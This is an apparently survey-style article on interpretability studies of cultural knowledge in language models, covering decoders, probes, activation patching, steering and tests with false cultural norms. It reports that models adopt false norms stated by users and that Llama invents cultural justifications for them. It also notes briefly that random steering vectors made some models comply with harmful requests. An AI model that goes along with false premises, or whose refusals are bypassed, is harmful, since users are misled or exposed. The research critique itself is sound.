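Some countries also appeared in the decoder's output at much later layers than others. On BLEnD questions in Llama, which has 32 layers, the right country first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for China and 21.9 for Algeria. Algeria came last in the other two models as well. The average ranged from 14.4 for the United States to 25.9 for Algeria in Gemma, and from 13.7 for China to 26.2 for Algeria in Ministral. The CANDLE questions don't cover Algeria, and on those the last countries were Nepal in Gemma and Peru in Ministral.

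The measurement shows when the decoder can name the country from the activations of the instruction, which may be much later than when the model starts to use it. BLEnD's questions name the country, as in "What is the most popular domestic vacation spot for people from Greece?", so a model asked about Algeria has the word "Algeria" from the start. If the decoder names less-documented countries later, that may not mean the model has fewer layers left to find an answer that fits them, so it may not explain mistakes about Algeria.

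The average also depends on how often the decoder names a country at all. Suppose it has a 20% chance of naming China at every layer and a 5% chance of naming Algeria. Counting only the questions for which the country appeared, the first mention in a 32-layer model would come at about the 5th layer on average for China and about the 12th for Algeria. Algeria would seem to emerge later even though nothing had developed inside the model.

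The decoder seems to name less-documented countries less often. Yu and colleagues searched its output for the names of cultures, using a dictionary that counts "Persian" as Iran and "Andean" as Peru. For Llama on CANDLE questions, the culture it named was correct 58.3% of the time for the United States but only 29.2% for Nepal. Plotting the share of correct mentions at each layer would separate the two explanations. The curve should rise late for a country that the model identifies late, and stay low throughout for a country that the decoder rarely mentions.

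### Japan, the United States and the Inuit

When the decoder named the wrong culture, it most often named Japan for Llama, the United States for Gemma and the Inuit for Ministral. These mistakes might seem to reveal each model's default culture.

The Ministral result makes this interpretation doubtful. On BLEnD, Inuit was the most common wrong answer from Ministral's decoder for nine of the ten countries, including Ethiopia and the United States. A model trained on ordinary web text is unlikely to assume its users are Inuit. Similarly, the Maasai of East Africa were among the five most common wrong answers from Gemma's decoder for all ten countries. The Inuit and the Maasai are stock examples of "a culture" in textbooks, and a decoder that detects only that a question is about customs may fill in one of these.

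Japan could play the same role for Llama, in which case processing the Korean snack question may never have involved Japan. The American answers from Gemma look more like a real default, since Khanuja and colleagues also found an Anglophone lean in an older Gemma model. However, studies of default cultures conflict, and Gemma's decoder is a version of Gemma, so the decoder may add an American assumption.

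### One paper, two methods

Earlier versions of the paper, from August 2025 and January 2026, used a different method, CultureScope. It built on Patchscopes, which uses a model to describe its own activations without extra training. CultureScope added together the activations of the nouns and verbs in the model's answer and inserted the sum into a prompt made of lists of related terms, which the model then continued. When the model answered "Zakynthos" to the question about Greek holidays, it continued the list with items such as Mykonos, Santorini and Turkey. A filter then removed the items least similar to the question.

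Yu and colleagues used these lists to measure "cultural flattening", in which a model represents one culture through another's characteristics. For each item they compared g, the number of times it appeared for a culture, with E, the number expected if items were spread independently of culture:

contribution = (g − E)² / E if g is above E, and 0 otherwise

The flattening score from culture A to culture B adds up A's contributions for every item that is also more frequent than expected for B. Countries with little text online had relatively low scores, and the paper concluded that they are less susceptible to cultural bias, probably because the models contain so little information about them.

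This result could be an artifact of the score, which is a total rather than a share. If an item appears 90 times for a country when we'd expect 40, it adds 62.5 to the score. For a country with a list a tenth as long, the same item might appear 9 times when we'd expect 4, which adds 6.25. The second country would get a much lower score even if its list overlapped with other countries' lists just as much.

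A multiple-choice test gave little independent support. One wrong option in each question came from a country in the same region. Llama chose that option in 19% of questions about less-documented countries and 20% of all questions. The rates were 19% and 19% for Aya Expanse, and 21% and 20% for Qwen2.5.

The two versions of CultureScope also report different results for the United States, both for Llama on BLEnD. In one version, the United States, Iran and China are among the countries that most influence how Llama represents other countries. In the other, the United States and Britain have relatively weak links of this kind, which the paper presents as a sign that the score works.

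CulTrace then changed almost every part of the method:

| | CultureScope | CulTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | The model's answer | The instruction before the answer |
| Decoder | The model itself, without training | The model with a trained adapter for each layer |
| Output | A list of related terms | A sentence |
| Main measurement | Overlap between countries' lists | The layer where the right country first appears |
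| Less-documented countries | Less susceptible to bias | Identified later |

The results in the last row could both be true, since a model could identify Algeria late without confusing it with another country. But an auditor using CultureScope would worry least about the countries that CulTrace presents as the most difficult. Both methods used Llama and BLEnD, so the difference in emphasis comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

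### Does the decoder read the activations or guess?

In one of several checks on CulTrace, Yu and colleagues gave the decoder random vectors in place of activations. Real activations led to sentences more similar to the model's answers, which they take as evidence that the cultural content comes from the activations. This test is fairly easy to pass, because random vectors look nothing like the decoder's training inputs. Activations from the same question about another country would be a stricter comparison.

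Another check used science questions to test whether the decoder reports culture where there is none. One published example asks how best to control a mosquito population, and Gemma answered that the mortality rate should increase. None of the decoder's 34 sentences, one per layer, mentions a culture, which is reassuring, but none gives Gemma's answer either. The decoder described the conservation of energy at layer 13, a limit on offspring at layer 28, and a plan to let the population grow without constraints at the last layer. It apparently detected that the question was about populations and made up the rest.

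The researchers also compared CulTrace with a decoder that received the activations of the whole prompt, including the question. The gap was smallest in the middle-to-late layers, which they interpret as evidence that the instruction's activations capture the model's reasoning by that point. The gap would also be small if those activations contained a good copy of the question and the decoder answered it from its own knowledge.

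CulTrace tested the adapters on facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text, and accuracy differed by less than three percentage points between layers. The first layers have had little chance to retrieve a currency, so if the decoder is about as accurate with them as with later layers, it is probably supplying the currency itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this explanation in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained decoders on the LatentQA data for Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, then gave ordinary copies of the same models the original text but no activations. On questions about facts, the copy of Llama was right 64% of the time, the same as the decoder. For Ministral, the copy scored 68% and the decoder 61%. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a decoder has learned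 anything about the target model beyond that model's input text.

Li and colleagues also trained target models on biographies of fictional people, whose countries and favourite foods the decoder couldn't have learned beforehand. In the first version, these details fitted the stereotypes for each name. The second version shuffled the details among the people, and the third used invented names, countries and foods. Llama's decoder named the right country for 72% of questions in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third.

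With the shuffled biographies, the decoder's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned. This is an especially serious problem for research on culture. If a target model had learned that a woman called Yuki grew up in Peru, the decoder might still answer "Japan", and a researcher would wrongly attribute the stereotype to the target model.

Some of these failures may happen because the facts are hard to read from the activations with any method. In a related experiment with invented details, linear probes were right only 18 to 38% of the time, about as often as the decoders.

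More varied training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples, which combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words just before or after the ones whose activations the decoder receives. On their own version of the shuffled biographies, accuracy for open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. The prompt contained only the person's name, so these decoders were reading at least some information that wasn't in the text.

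At 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that their decoders often guess incorrectly and, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, frequently answer even when their confidence is low. Researchers can check an answer about a fictional person against the biography, but they have no such record of what a model assumes about authority or family duty. They would need to steer or patch the activations to check a decoder's sentence about those assumptions.

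## When a model applies the wrong norm, is the right one missing or overridden?

Suppose someone asks what to do with a present at a party in Indonesia, and a model recommends opening it at once, as an American host might. The model may never have learned that Indonesians usually put a present aside to open later, or it may have learned this but something else determined its answer. If researchers change the model's activations and the Indonesian custom then appears in its answer, the information wasn't missing. Three studies combine internal measurements with tests of the answers, and each attributes the error to a different step.

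### Naming the country

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much a model's answers improve when the prompt names a country. Their test has about 12,000 questions on Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, each with two options, one of them usually American. One question asks which city the user most likely lives in, with Chicago and Istanbul as the options. For Turkey, they computed

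gap = (accuracy in English with "I live in Turkey") − (accuracy in Turkish without it)

The gap was 37 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 35 for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual.

The two prompts also differ in language, so a model that works better in English would show a gap too. That can't be the main explanation, because the gap shrank greatly when Veselovsky and colleagues kept the question in the local language and added one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira".

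A bigger problem is that "I live in Turkey" nearly answers some of the questions. In Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised accuracy from 43% to 100% on the city questions, but only from 75% to 86% on CulturalBench, which asks about customs. GPT-4o refused 64% of the city questions when the prompt gave no country, which seems sensible because they ask where a stranger lives. The gap therefore reflects both unused cultural knowledge and missing information about the user, and the part that concerns customs may be much smaller than the headline figures.

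### Where the country takes effect

Veselovsky and colleagues then used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. A common problem with patching is that the copied activation may already contain the finished answer. To detect this, they labelled the options with letters in one prompt and numbers in the other.

For example, the Russian prompt might offer (A) George and (B) Sergey as common names, while the English prompt offers (1) George and (2) Sergey. The researchers copy the last token's activation from the Russian run into the English run. If the model still answers "1", the patch had no effect. If it answers "B", the patch copied the finished answer. If it answers "2", the activation carried a preference for the Russian name, which later layers converted into the English prompt's label for that name.

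Patching between about layers 23 and 30 made answers like "2" more likely, whether the cue was the language or a sentence naming the country. The effect was weaker for language alone. Both cues therefore seem to work through the same layers. However, Veselovsky and colleagues don't describe reversing the order of the options between the two prompts, so the activation may have carried "the second option" instead of anything about Russia.

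They also built steering vectors from the difference between questions that name a country and the same questions without it. These are the percentages of culturally appropriate answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| | Language only | Vector from English questions | Vector from translated questions | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
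| Russia | 55.1 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

The English vector carries over unevenly to other languages. It closed almost three quarters of the gap for Russia, but only about 15% for France and 13% for Bangladesh. The effect also carries over between tasks. A vector built only from questions about first names raised accuracy on cities from 43% to 67%, but on CulturalBench only from 75% to 77%. The vector seems to affect where the model assumes the user is more than which customs it describes.

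Veselovsky and colleagues also tested a "universal" vector, the average of the vectors for all the other countries. Such a vector might only push the model away from the American option, so they repeated the test with five options, one from each country. A model that ruled out the American option and guessed among the rest would score 25%. With the universal vector, Gemma scored clearly above that for Russia (57%), Bangladesh (54%) and Turkey (44%), but only 29% for France.

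Steering may also produce fewer stereotypes than prompting. GPT-4o compared pairs of stories, recipes and other texts, and judged the steered text more stereotypical in 10% of Turkish comparisons and the prompted text in 22%. Steering did better in every language except French, although the difference in Bengali was negligible. GPT-4o also judged the steered texts more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish.

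Some of the published examples cast doubt on these judgements, because the answers avoid clichés about the target country partly by describing somewhere else. When the model was asked for a traditional dance and steered towards Turkey, it described the dabke, which comes from the Levant. When steered towards Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, which it correctly placed in Tamil Nadu, India. When steered towards Russia, it gave a recipe for Ukrainian borscht.

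### Gods that models recognise but don't name

Naming the country doesn't always help. Chelombitko and colleagues named the culture in every question and still got mostly wrong answers. They took 27 roles from an index of folk-tale motifs, such as the sun god, and listed who fills each role in ten mythologies, including the Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese ones. They then gave 18 open models, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, three tests:

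| Test | Given | To find | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Name and role | Culture | 79% |
| Multiple choice | Culture, role and ten names | Name | 67% |
| Free answer | Culture and role | Name | 26% |

Guessing would score 10% on the first two tests. In every model, the most common result was a correct probe and a wrong free answer, at 51 to 76% of entries. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well but suppress the right name when they generate an answer.

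The probe doesn't support this conclusion, because it tests the link from a name to a culture, while the free question requires a link from a role to a name. Someone who hears the name Väinämöinen may guess that he is Finnish without being able to say who stole fire in Finnish mythology. A classifier that saw only the letters of the names already reached 60%. If the model lacks the link from role to name, it has no correct answer to suppress.

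The multiple-choice test is a fairer comparison, but people also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall one. The options may clarify the question too. In the published list of entries, one role is "thunder-god's weapon" and the expected Greek answer is Zeus, although the paper elsewhere describes the same role as the supreme sky god. If the models received the first description, "thunderbolt" would have been a reasonable answer that counted as wrong. A list of ten gods would have made it clear that the answer should be a god.

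Five models did better on multiple choice than the probe did on their activations, so the three scores also don't form a sequence in which information is lost at each step. The largest Gemma 4 model, for instance, chose the right name 95% of the time, while its probe reached only 69%.

The models' wrong answers about mythology look more like guesses than like a dominant culture taking over. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time. If a famous god such as Zeus were overriding less famous ones, the model should give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Chelombitko and colleagues describe the typical errors as refusals, hedges and wrong figures from the right mythology.

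The pattern did appear in the multiple-choice questions about Rome, where 49% of the errors were the Greek counterpart of the correct answer. Some of these may not be real errors, since the paper's list gives Prometheus as the thief of fire in both mythologies.

The internal measurements don't settle the matter either. With the logit lens, the right name began to appear only in the last 12% of layers. Patching activations between questions about different cultures had the largest effect in the last quarter of the network. But near the end, an activation contains the name that the model is about to give, so copying the activation should transfer that name whether or not the model suppressed anything. Veselovsky and colleagues addressed this problem with their letters and numbers.

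The best evidence that the model had some of the names it failed to produce is that it produced them when prompted in another language. It did 24 percentage points better on Greek entries in English than in Modern Greek, but slightly better on Chinese and Finnish entries in their own languages. Counting an entry as correct if either language worked raised the success rate by 8 points over the better single language. A comparison with additional English wordings suggested that this gain came from switching languages and not just from having more attempts. Most entries still failed in both languages.

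### A birthday present in Indonesia

Models may also have to deal with a false statement about a culture. *The Culture Within* introduces CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. The prompt may add any of these sentences:

- Country: "This interaction takes place in Indonesia."
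- True norm: "Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving."
- False norm: "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving."

The models wrote their advice freely, and two other language models judged whether it matched the documented custom. Each judge agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. These are the percentages of answers that matched:

| Prompt includes | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
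|---|---|---|---|
| No country or norm | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When no country was named, the models scored 22 to 26 points higher on scenarios from five English-speaking countries than on the rest. Their wrong answers often assumed direct, punctual and informal behaviour. For example, they recommended using first names at work and called a fifteen-minute delay unprofessional.

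The activations show a similar default. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and computed

shift = |h with country − h without country| / |h without country|

Naming the United States produced the smallest shift of all 75 countries in all three models. In Llama and Gemma, it was about half the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. Countries with larger shifts also gained more from being named, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. These results are better evidence of an internal assumption than the comparison of finished answers that Khanuja and colleagues used to measure the default culture. The default seems to be more American than generally English-speaking, since New Zealand had only the 31st smallest shift in Gemma.

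### Blocking the false norm

To find out whether a false norm removes the model's knowledge, the researchers stopped attention heads from carrying information from the norm's tokens into the answer. The sentence stayed in the prompt, but the answer could no longer draw on it directly. They separated scenarios that a model had answered correctly from the country alone from those it had not:

| Matching answers with a false norm (%) | Llama | Gemma |
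|---|---|---|
| Previously correct, norm intact | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Previously correct, norm blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Previously incorrect, norm intact | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Previously incorrect, norm blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Blocking the norm restored most of the answers that the models could give before, but few others. This method doesn't work on most of Qwen's layers, so for Qwen the researchers instead replaced the activations at the norm's tokens with an average from the scenario. In cases where Qwen had previously been correct, this raised the share of matching answers from 53.3% to 93.4%.

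*The Culture Within* concludes that the models keep their knowledge while the false norm overrides it, but the experiment doesn't show that a model represents the true custom when it recommends the false one. The models do keep their knowledge in one sense, as expected, because a sentence in a prompt doesn't change their weights. Each activation also depends only on earlier text, so a norm stated after the country can't affect the activations at the country's name. Blocking the norm is close to deleting it from the prompt, and the model then answers much as it did when the prompt didn't include the norm.

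The norm seems to take effect mainly within a few layers. Blocking only layers 12 to 15 in Llama produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking only layers 18 to 23 in Gemma produced 86%, while blocking later layers did almost nothing. Eight attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect of those four layers in Llama, but the eight strongest heads in Gemma accounted for only about a fifth. When true and false norms were erased at different depths, both had their effect at nearly the same layers, so the models seem to process a stated norm the same way whether or not it is right.

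### Do the models notice the conflict?

If a model compared a norm with what it knows about a country, its activation should contain something that neither the norm nor the country produces alone. The researchers measured this as

interaction = h(country and norm) − h(country) − h(norm) + h(neither)

Suppose one number in the activation is 1 with neither sentence, 3 with only the country, 2 with only the norm and 7 with both. The country adds 2 and the norm adds 1, so adding both to the original 1 would give 4. The interaction is the remaining 3 of the 7.

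*The Culture Within* identifies the direction along which this interaction differs between true and false norms, then tests whether that direction predicts when the model will resist a false norm, meaning that its answer matches the documented custom anyway. The AUROC was 0.575 for Llama and Gemma, barely better than guessing, and 0.731 for Qwen, which resists most often. Linear probes trained on the outcome did better, reaching 0.791, 0.841 and 0.917 before the model began its answer. Most of the information those probes used was present even when the prompt gave the norm without the country. The paper therefore describes the problem as a failure of arbitration, in which the model doesn't weigh the stated norm against what it has learned.

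This is plausible for Llama and Gemma, although a single direction may miss part of the comparison. The explanation also fits the blocking results, but the results would be the same if the model never retrieved the true custom once the prompt had supplied another.

### A mistake or a premise?

Following a false norm isn't always a mistake. A user who writes that gifts are opened immediately may be describing their own family, or setting up a hypothetical case. The researchers examined 12 cases in which Qwen had to choose between two options and chose the false norm. In all 12, its reasoning treated the norm as a condition of the scenario.

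Llama more often turned the false norm into a claim about the country. It said that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden when given only the country, but impolite there when given the false norm. In 8 of 12 multiple-choice cases, it went beyond accepting the user's premise and invented a cultural justification, such as that men in Spain consider the left hand unclean.

The researchers then changed how the prompt introduced the same false norm:

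| Matching answers (%) | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| No source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the norm came from a guide. Naming the country lowered the share of matching answers from 28.4% to 17.9% in Llama and from 25.7% to 17.1% in Gemma, perhaps because a strange rule is more believable when it belongs to a particular place.

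The effect of doubt may not come entirely from cultural knowledge. Qwen matched the documented custom in 91% of cases when the user expressed doubt, compared with about 75% when it was given only the country. The user's doubt can't have taught it the extra customs. But the false norm identifies the relevant behaviour, and the doubt implies that the opposite is right. A model could therefore answer the gift question by reversing the stated norm, without using any knowledge of Indonesia. Adding the same doubt to true norms would test this, but the researchers varied the presentation only for false ones.

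### Training can make the problem worse

The researchers also trained the models on good answers to questions that named only a country. On new scenarios from the same countries, Llama's share of matching answers rose from 58.6% to 70.4%. But when the prompt contained a false norm, the share fell from 17.3% to 5.7% for Llama, from 16.8% to 4.0% for Gemma, and from 40.8% to 15.3% for Qwen.

More knowledge about a country didn't protect the models from false claims, but it may not be why they became easier to mislead. The training examples never contained a false claim, so the models may have learned to agree with whatever the prompt stated. That would also explain why they followed true norms almost every time after this training.

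Adding examples that corrected false norms raised resistance to between 85% and 92%, and resistance was just as high for eight countries left out of training. But performance fell by 5 to 7 points when the norm was true. The models also became less likely to follow a genuine request, such as a host asking a guest to do something unusual.

In scenarios from new countries, the retrained Llama gave the right advice 68.2% of the time when given only the country, yet it resisted 85.9% of false norms. One possible explanation is that recognising a wrong custom is easier than thinking of the right one. Another is that the false norms, which a language model wrote, share a style that Llama learned to detect during the retraining.

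Changing a single feature was much less effective than training. In Qwen, one sparse autoencoder feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers. It was active on 89% of answers that resisted and 37% of those that didn't. Switching it off left resistance at 46.2%, and switching it on raised resistance only to 49.5%. Tripling the feature's strength didn't increase resistance further. The feature seems to reflect a decision that depends on many other directions. The researchers tried this intervention only on Qwen. The best single features in Llama and Gemma were weaker predictors, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.66.

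### How much is really missing?

Even without a false norm, Llama gave wrong or incomplete advice in about 42% of scenarios that named the country. A multiple-choice version of CultureLens gives a rough estimate of how often the model knew the right norm in these cases. Llama chose the correct one of two options in about 64% of them. The figures for Gemma and Qwen were about 70% and 65%.

Random guessing would score 50%. If a model answers correctly when it has the relevant knowledge and guesses otherwise, a score of 64% means that it had the knowledge for about 28% of the questions. The same calculation gives about 40% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen. The true shares are probably lower, because the models chose correctly in 70 to 78% of all scenarios even when the prompt didn't name a country, so the options must contain clues to the answer. By this estimate, most of the failures with a named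 country come from missing knowledge.

Some of the remaining failures come from broad questions. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, but left out the documented custom of spending it with family. When the prompt mentioned a relevant value, Gemma put visiting family first. The advice about baths wasn't wrong, and a Hungarian might have given it too.

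The three explanations apply to different situations, so they can all be partly right. Poor elicitation is well supported for prompts that don't name the country, but the patching and steering evidence comes from a single Gemma model. Failure to arbitrate is a reasonable explanation when a prompt states a false norm, at least for the two smaller models in CultureLens, which were tested only in English. The evidence for suppression at the output comes from the most models, 18, but it is the weakest, because the mythology results could also occur if the models had learned the names poorly.

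Chelombitko and colleagues suggest remedies at the output, including retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt. Retrieval could supply a missing god or custom, but if the document is wrong, the model will probably repeat the error, since all three CultureLens models rejected a false norm least often when it came from a guide.

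## How can a probe report a cultural pattern that is not there?

CultureLens covers 75 countries, which is a lot for research on culture but very few for training a probe. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe can fit any pattern across 75 countries, including one a researcher invented.

### Every division of 75 countries fits

Suppose a researcher averages the activations for each country and trains a linear probe to separate individualist countries from collectivist ones. If there are n countries and each average h_i contains d numbers, the probe needs weights w and a constant b such that

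w·h_i + b = y_i for every country i

where y_i is 1 for an individualist country and −1 for a collectivist one. This is a system of n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns, namely the d weights and b. The equations are independent if the averages are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Independent equations have a solution for any values of y_i as long as n is no greater than d + 1. Here we have 75 equations and 4,097 unknowns.

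There are 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22) ways to divide 75 countries into two groups, and the probe can separate the groups perfectly in every case, even if they are divided by whether the country's name has an even or odd number of letters. The probe can also fit any set of scores perfectly, since y_i can be any number. We therefore learn nothing about the model from a perfect fit.

The limit is easier to see when each activation has only two numbers. A straight line can separate three points by label for all eight ways of assigning them two labels, unless the points lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

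More data helps, but only if each point has its own label. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover showed that half of all divisions are still separable when n = 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 points for Llama. The share then falls quickly towards zero as n grows. CultureLens has 9,261 scenarios, so if each had its own random label, a probe could hardly fit them all. But in a study of national values, all scenarios about a country share that country's label, so the probe still has only 75 labels to fit.

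### Recognising a country and looking up its score

This causes a problem even if the researcher tests the probe on new prompts. CultureLens has about 123 scenarios per country, so a random split will put nearly every country in both the training set and the test set. Suppose an activation contains one number each for Japan, the United States and Brazil, which is 1 when the prompt names that country and 0 otherwise. If the countries' individualism scores are 40, 90 and 30, the weights w = (40, 90, 30) give the right score for every new prompt that names one of them.

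If we replace the scores with random ones, such as 70, 10 and 55, the weights (70, 10, 55) work just as well, because the probe is only a lookup table. For a prompt about Kenya, where all three input numbers are 0, it predicts a score of 0. Researchers who want to show that a model has an individualism direction must therefore train the probe without any prompts about some countries, then test it on those countries.

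*The Culture Within* trained probes to predict whether a model would resist a false norm in a particular scenario, with the same countries in training and testing. A probe could therefore score above chance just by learning for which countries the model resists most often. To prevent this, the researchers ranked the probe's scores within each country before computing the AUROC, so a probe that had learned only this would score 0.5, the chance level. They also never split scenarios based on the same norm between training and testing.

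### Galton's problem

Leaving out single countries isn't enough if their neighbours remain. In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between marriage customs and rules of descent across several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have inherited their customs from a common source or copied them from each other, in which case they weren't independent evidence. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

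The same thing can happen with a probe trained on Denmark and Norway and tested on Sweden. If it has learned that anything Scandinavian gets a high individualism score, it will be right about Sweden without having found a direction for individualism. Researchers should therefore also leave whole regions out of the training data. This makes the results much noisier, because 75 countries form perhaps ten regions. A failure is also hard to interpret, since a probe that has never seen East Asia may lack examples of an important kind of collectivism.

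*The Culture Within* measured how far apart countries are in each model's activations and compared this with how far apart they are in the World Values Survey. Across 43 countries, the correlation was 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. After the researchers controlled for geographic distance and shared region, it fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. Geography therefore explains some of the match but not all of it. This correction doesn't fully solve Galton's problem, because distant countries such as Britain and Australia can still share a language and much of their history.

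### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They were studying grammar, so they gave every word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. They then computed

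selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

More complex probes were hardly better than linear ones at the real task, but much better at the control task. Their high accuracy was therefore weaker evidence about the language model.

The equivalent test for culture is to shuffle the survey scores among the countries and train the probe again. If the probe's predictions correlate at 0.85 with the real scores and, after retraining, at 0.80 with the shuffled ones, nearly all of its success could come from recognizing each country and recalling its score. When Kim and colleagues shuffled lawmakers' scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15, because each lawmaker appeared only once and the probe had no memorized score to reuse.

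Shuffling is a weak control because neighbouring countries have similar real scores but not similar shuffled ones, so a probe can beat it using location alone. A stricter control would use a real but irrelevant quantity that also varies by region, such as average temperature. If probes predict temperature as well as individualism for countries they were not trained on, they are probably detecting geography rather than culture.

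A researcher can also find a false pattern by training many probes and reporting the best. With 75 countries, a useless probe's correlation with the true scores will typically be within about 0.12 of zero. But the best of 1,000 independent useless probes, roughly one for each attention head in a small model, will have a correlation of about 0.38. Picking the best layer can inflate a correlation in the same way. In *The Culture Within*, Gemma's correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.28 at the layer the researchers had fixed in advance, which they reported as their main result, and 0.53 at the best layer.

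### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can pass all of these tests and still detect something that has no effect on the model's answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe to read a grammatical property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could read the property, then checked how much worse the model had become at predicting words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, since removing any direction may do some damage.

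A probe's accuracy at reading a property did not predict how much the model relied on that property. To test reliance on a cultural pattern, researchers could remove everything that lets a linear probe predict individualism and then check whether the model's advice changes. Any change would be hard to attribute to individualism alone, because individualism is correlated with wealth and with speaking English, and removing one may partly remove the others.

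Llama's response to false norms shows that a cultural pattern can be readable in a model's activations even when it has little effect on the model's answers. Adding a false norm to the prompt hardly changed which countries were close together in Llama's activations (the distances with and without the norm had a correlation of 0.96), but far fewer of its answers then matched the documented custom. A researcher who looked only at the activations would have missed that the pattern had mostly stopped affecting the model's advice.

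### Steering, simple baselines and random vectors

Steering tests whether a direction has an effect, but simpler methods may have a larger effect. In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a concept such as baseball into its answers to unrelated instructions. Prompting and several other simple methods worked much better than steering with sparse autoencoder features.

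*Steering LLMs?* argues that part of the problem was the features' labels. It used forum posts that people had tagged by subject, and looked for features that were active on most posts with a tag and few others. GPT-4o rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

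Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. Steering with the new features came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but did worse than prompting. This is encouraging for sparse autoencoders, but the improvement depended on labelled posts. These features were attractive for studying culture mainly because they might reveal assumptions nobody had thought to label.

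Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record as detectors too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders trained on models with random weights. An automatic method rated many of their features about as interpretable as features from trained models. A feature with a sensible label such as "Japanese food" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept of Japanese food, because the feature may only reflect which words appear in the text.

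Random vectors can also change what a model does. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reports that steering in random directions made some models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Studies of culture are especially vulnerable because they often try to move a model away from an American default. Suppose a model chooses the American option in 80% of two-option questions. If a random vector damages the model so much that it guesses, the share of non-American answers will rise from 20% to 50%, which would look like a large improvement in cultural awareness.

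### Five things a probe may detect instead of culture

The language of a prompt can affect which countries a model writes about. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 open questions, such as which traditional dances exist, in each of 24 languages and told them to choose the place themselves. When the question was in Greek, 70% of the answers were about countries where Greek is an official language. The equivalent figure for English was 31%. A probe that compares activations from Greek and English prompts could detect this effect, or just the alphabet, and a researcher might mistake either for a difference in values.

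**Topic words.** The same models mentioned Greece unusually often on questions about beliefs and France on questions about history, so a test with many questions about legends would make a model's default look more Greek. Topic words can also raise a probe's score directly. In *The Culture Within*, a classifier given only the words that appeared in the prompt predicted Llama's resistance to false norms with an AUROC of 0.65. The probe on activations reached 0.79, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than the probe's score alone.

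If the Japanese scenarios are about Kenji and the American ones about Emily, a probe can tell them apart from the names alone. Using neutral names everywhere is difficult because models associate some names, especially East Asian and Russian ones, with a culture much more strongly than others. Giving the same set of names to every country avoids this problem.

**Prompt format.** With no country in the prompt, Gemma's free-form advice favoured English-speaking countries by 26 points. When Gemma chose between two written options, the gap fell to −1.4 points, a slight reversal. The gap also shrank in Llama and Qwen. Someone who used only multiple-choice questions might conclude that Gemma does not default to English-speaking countries.

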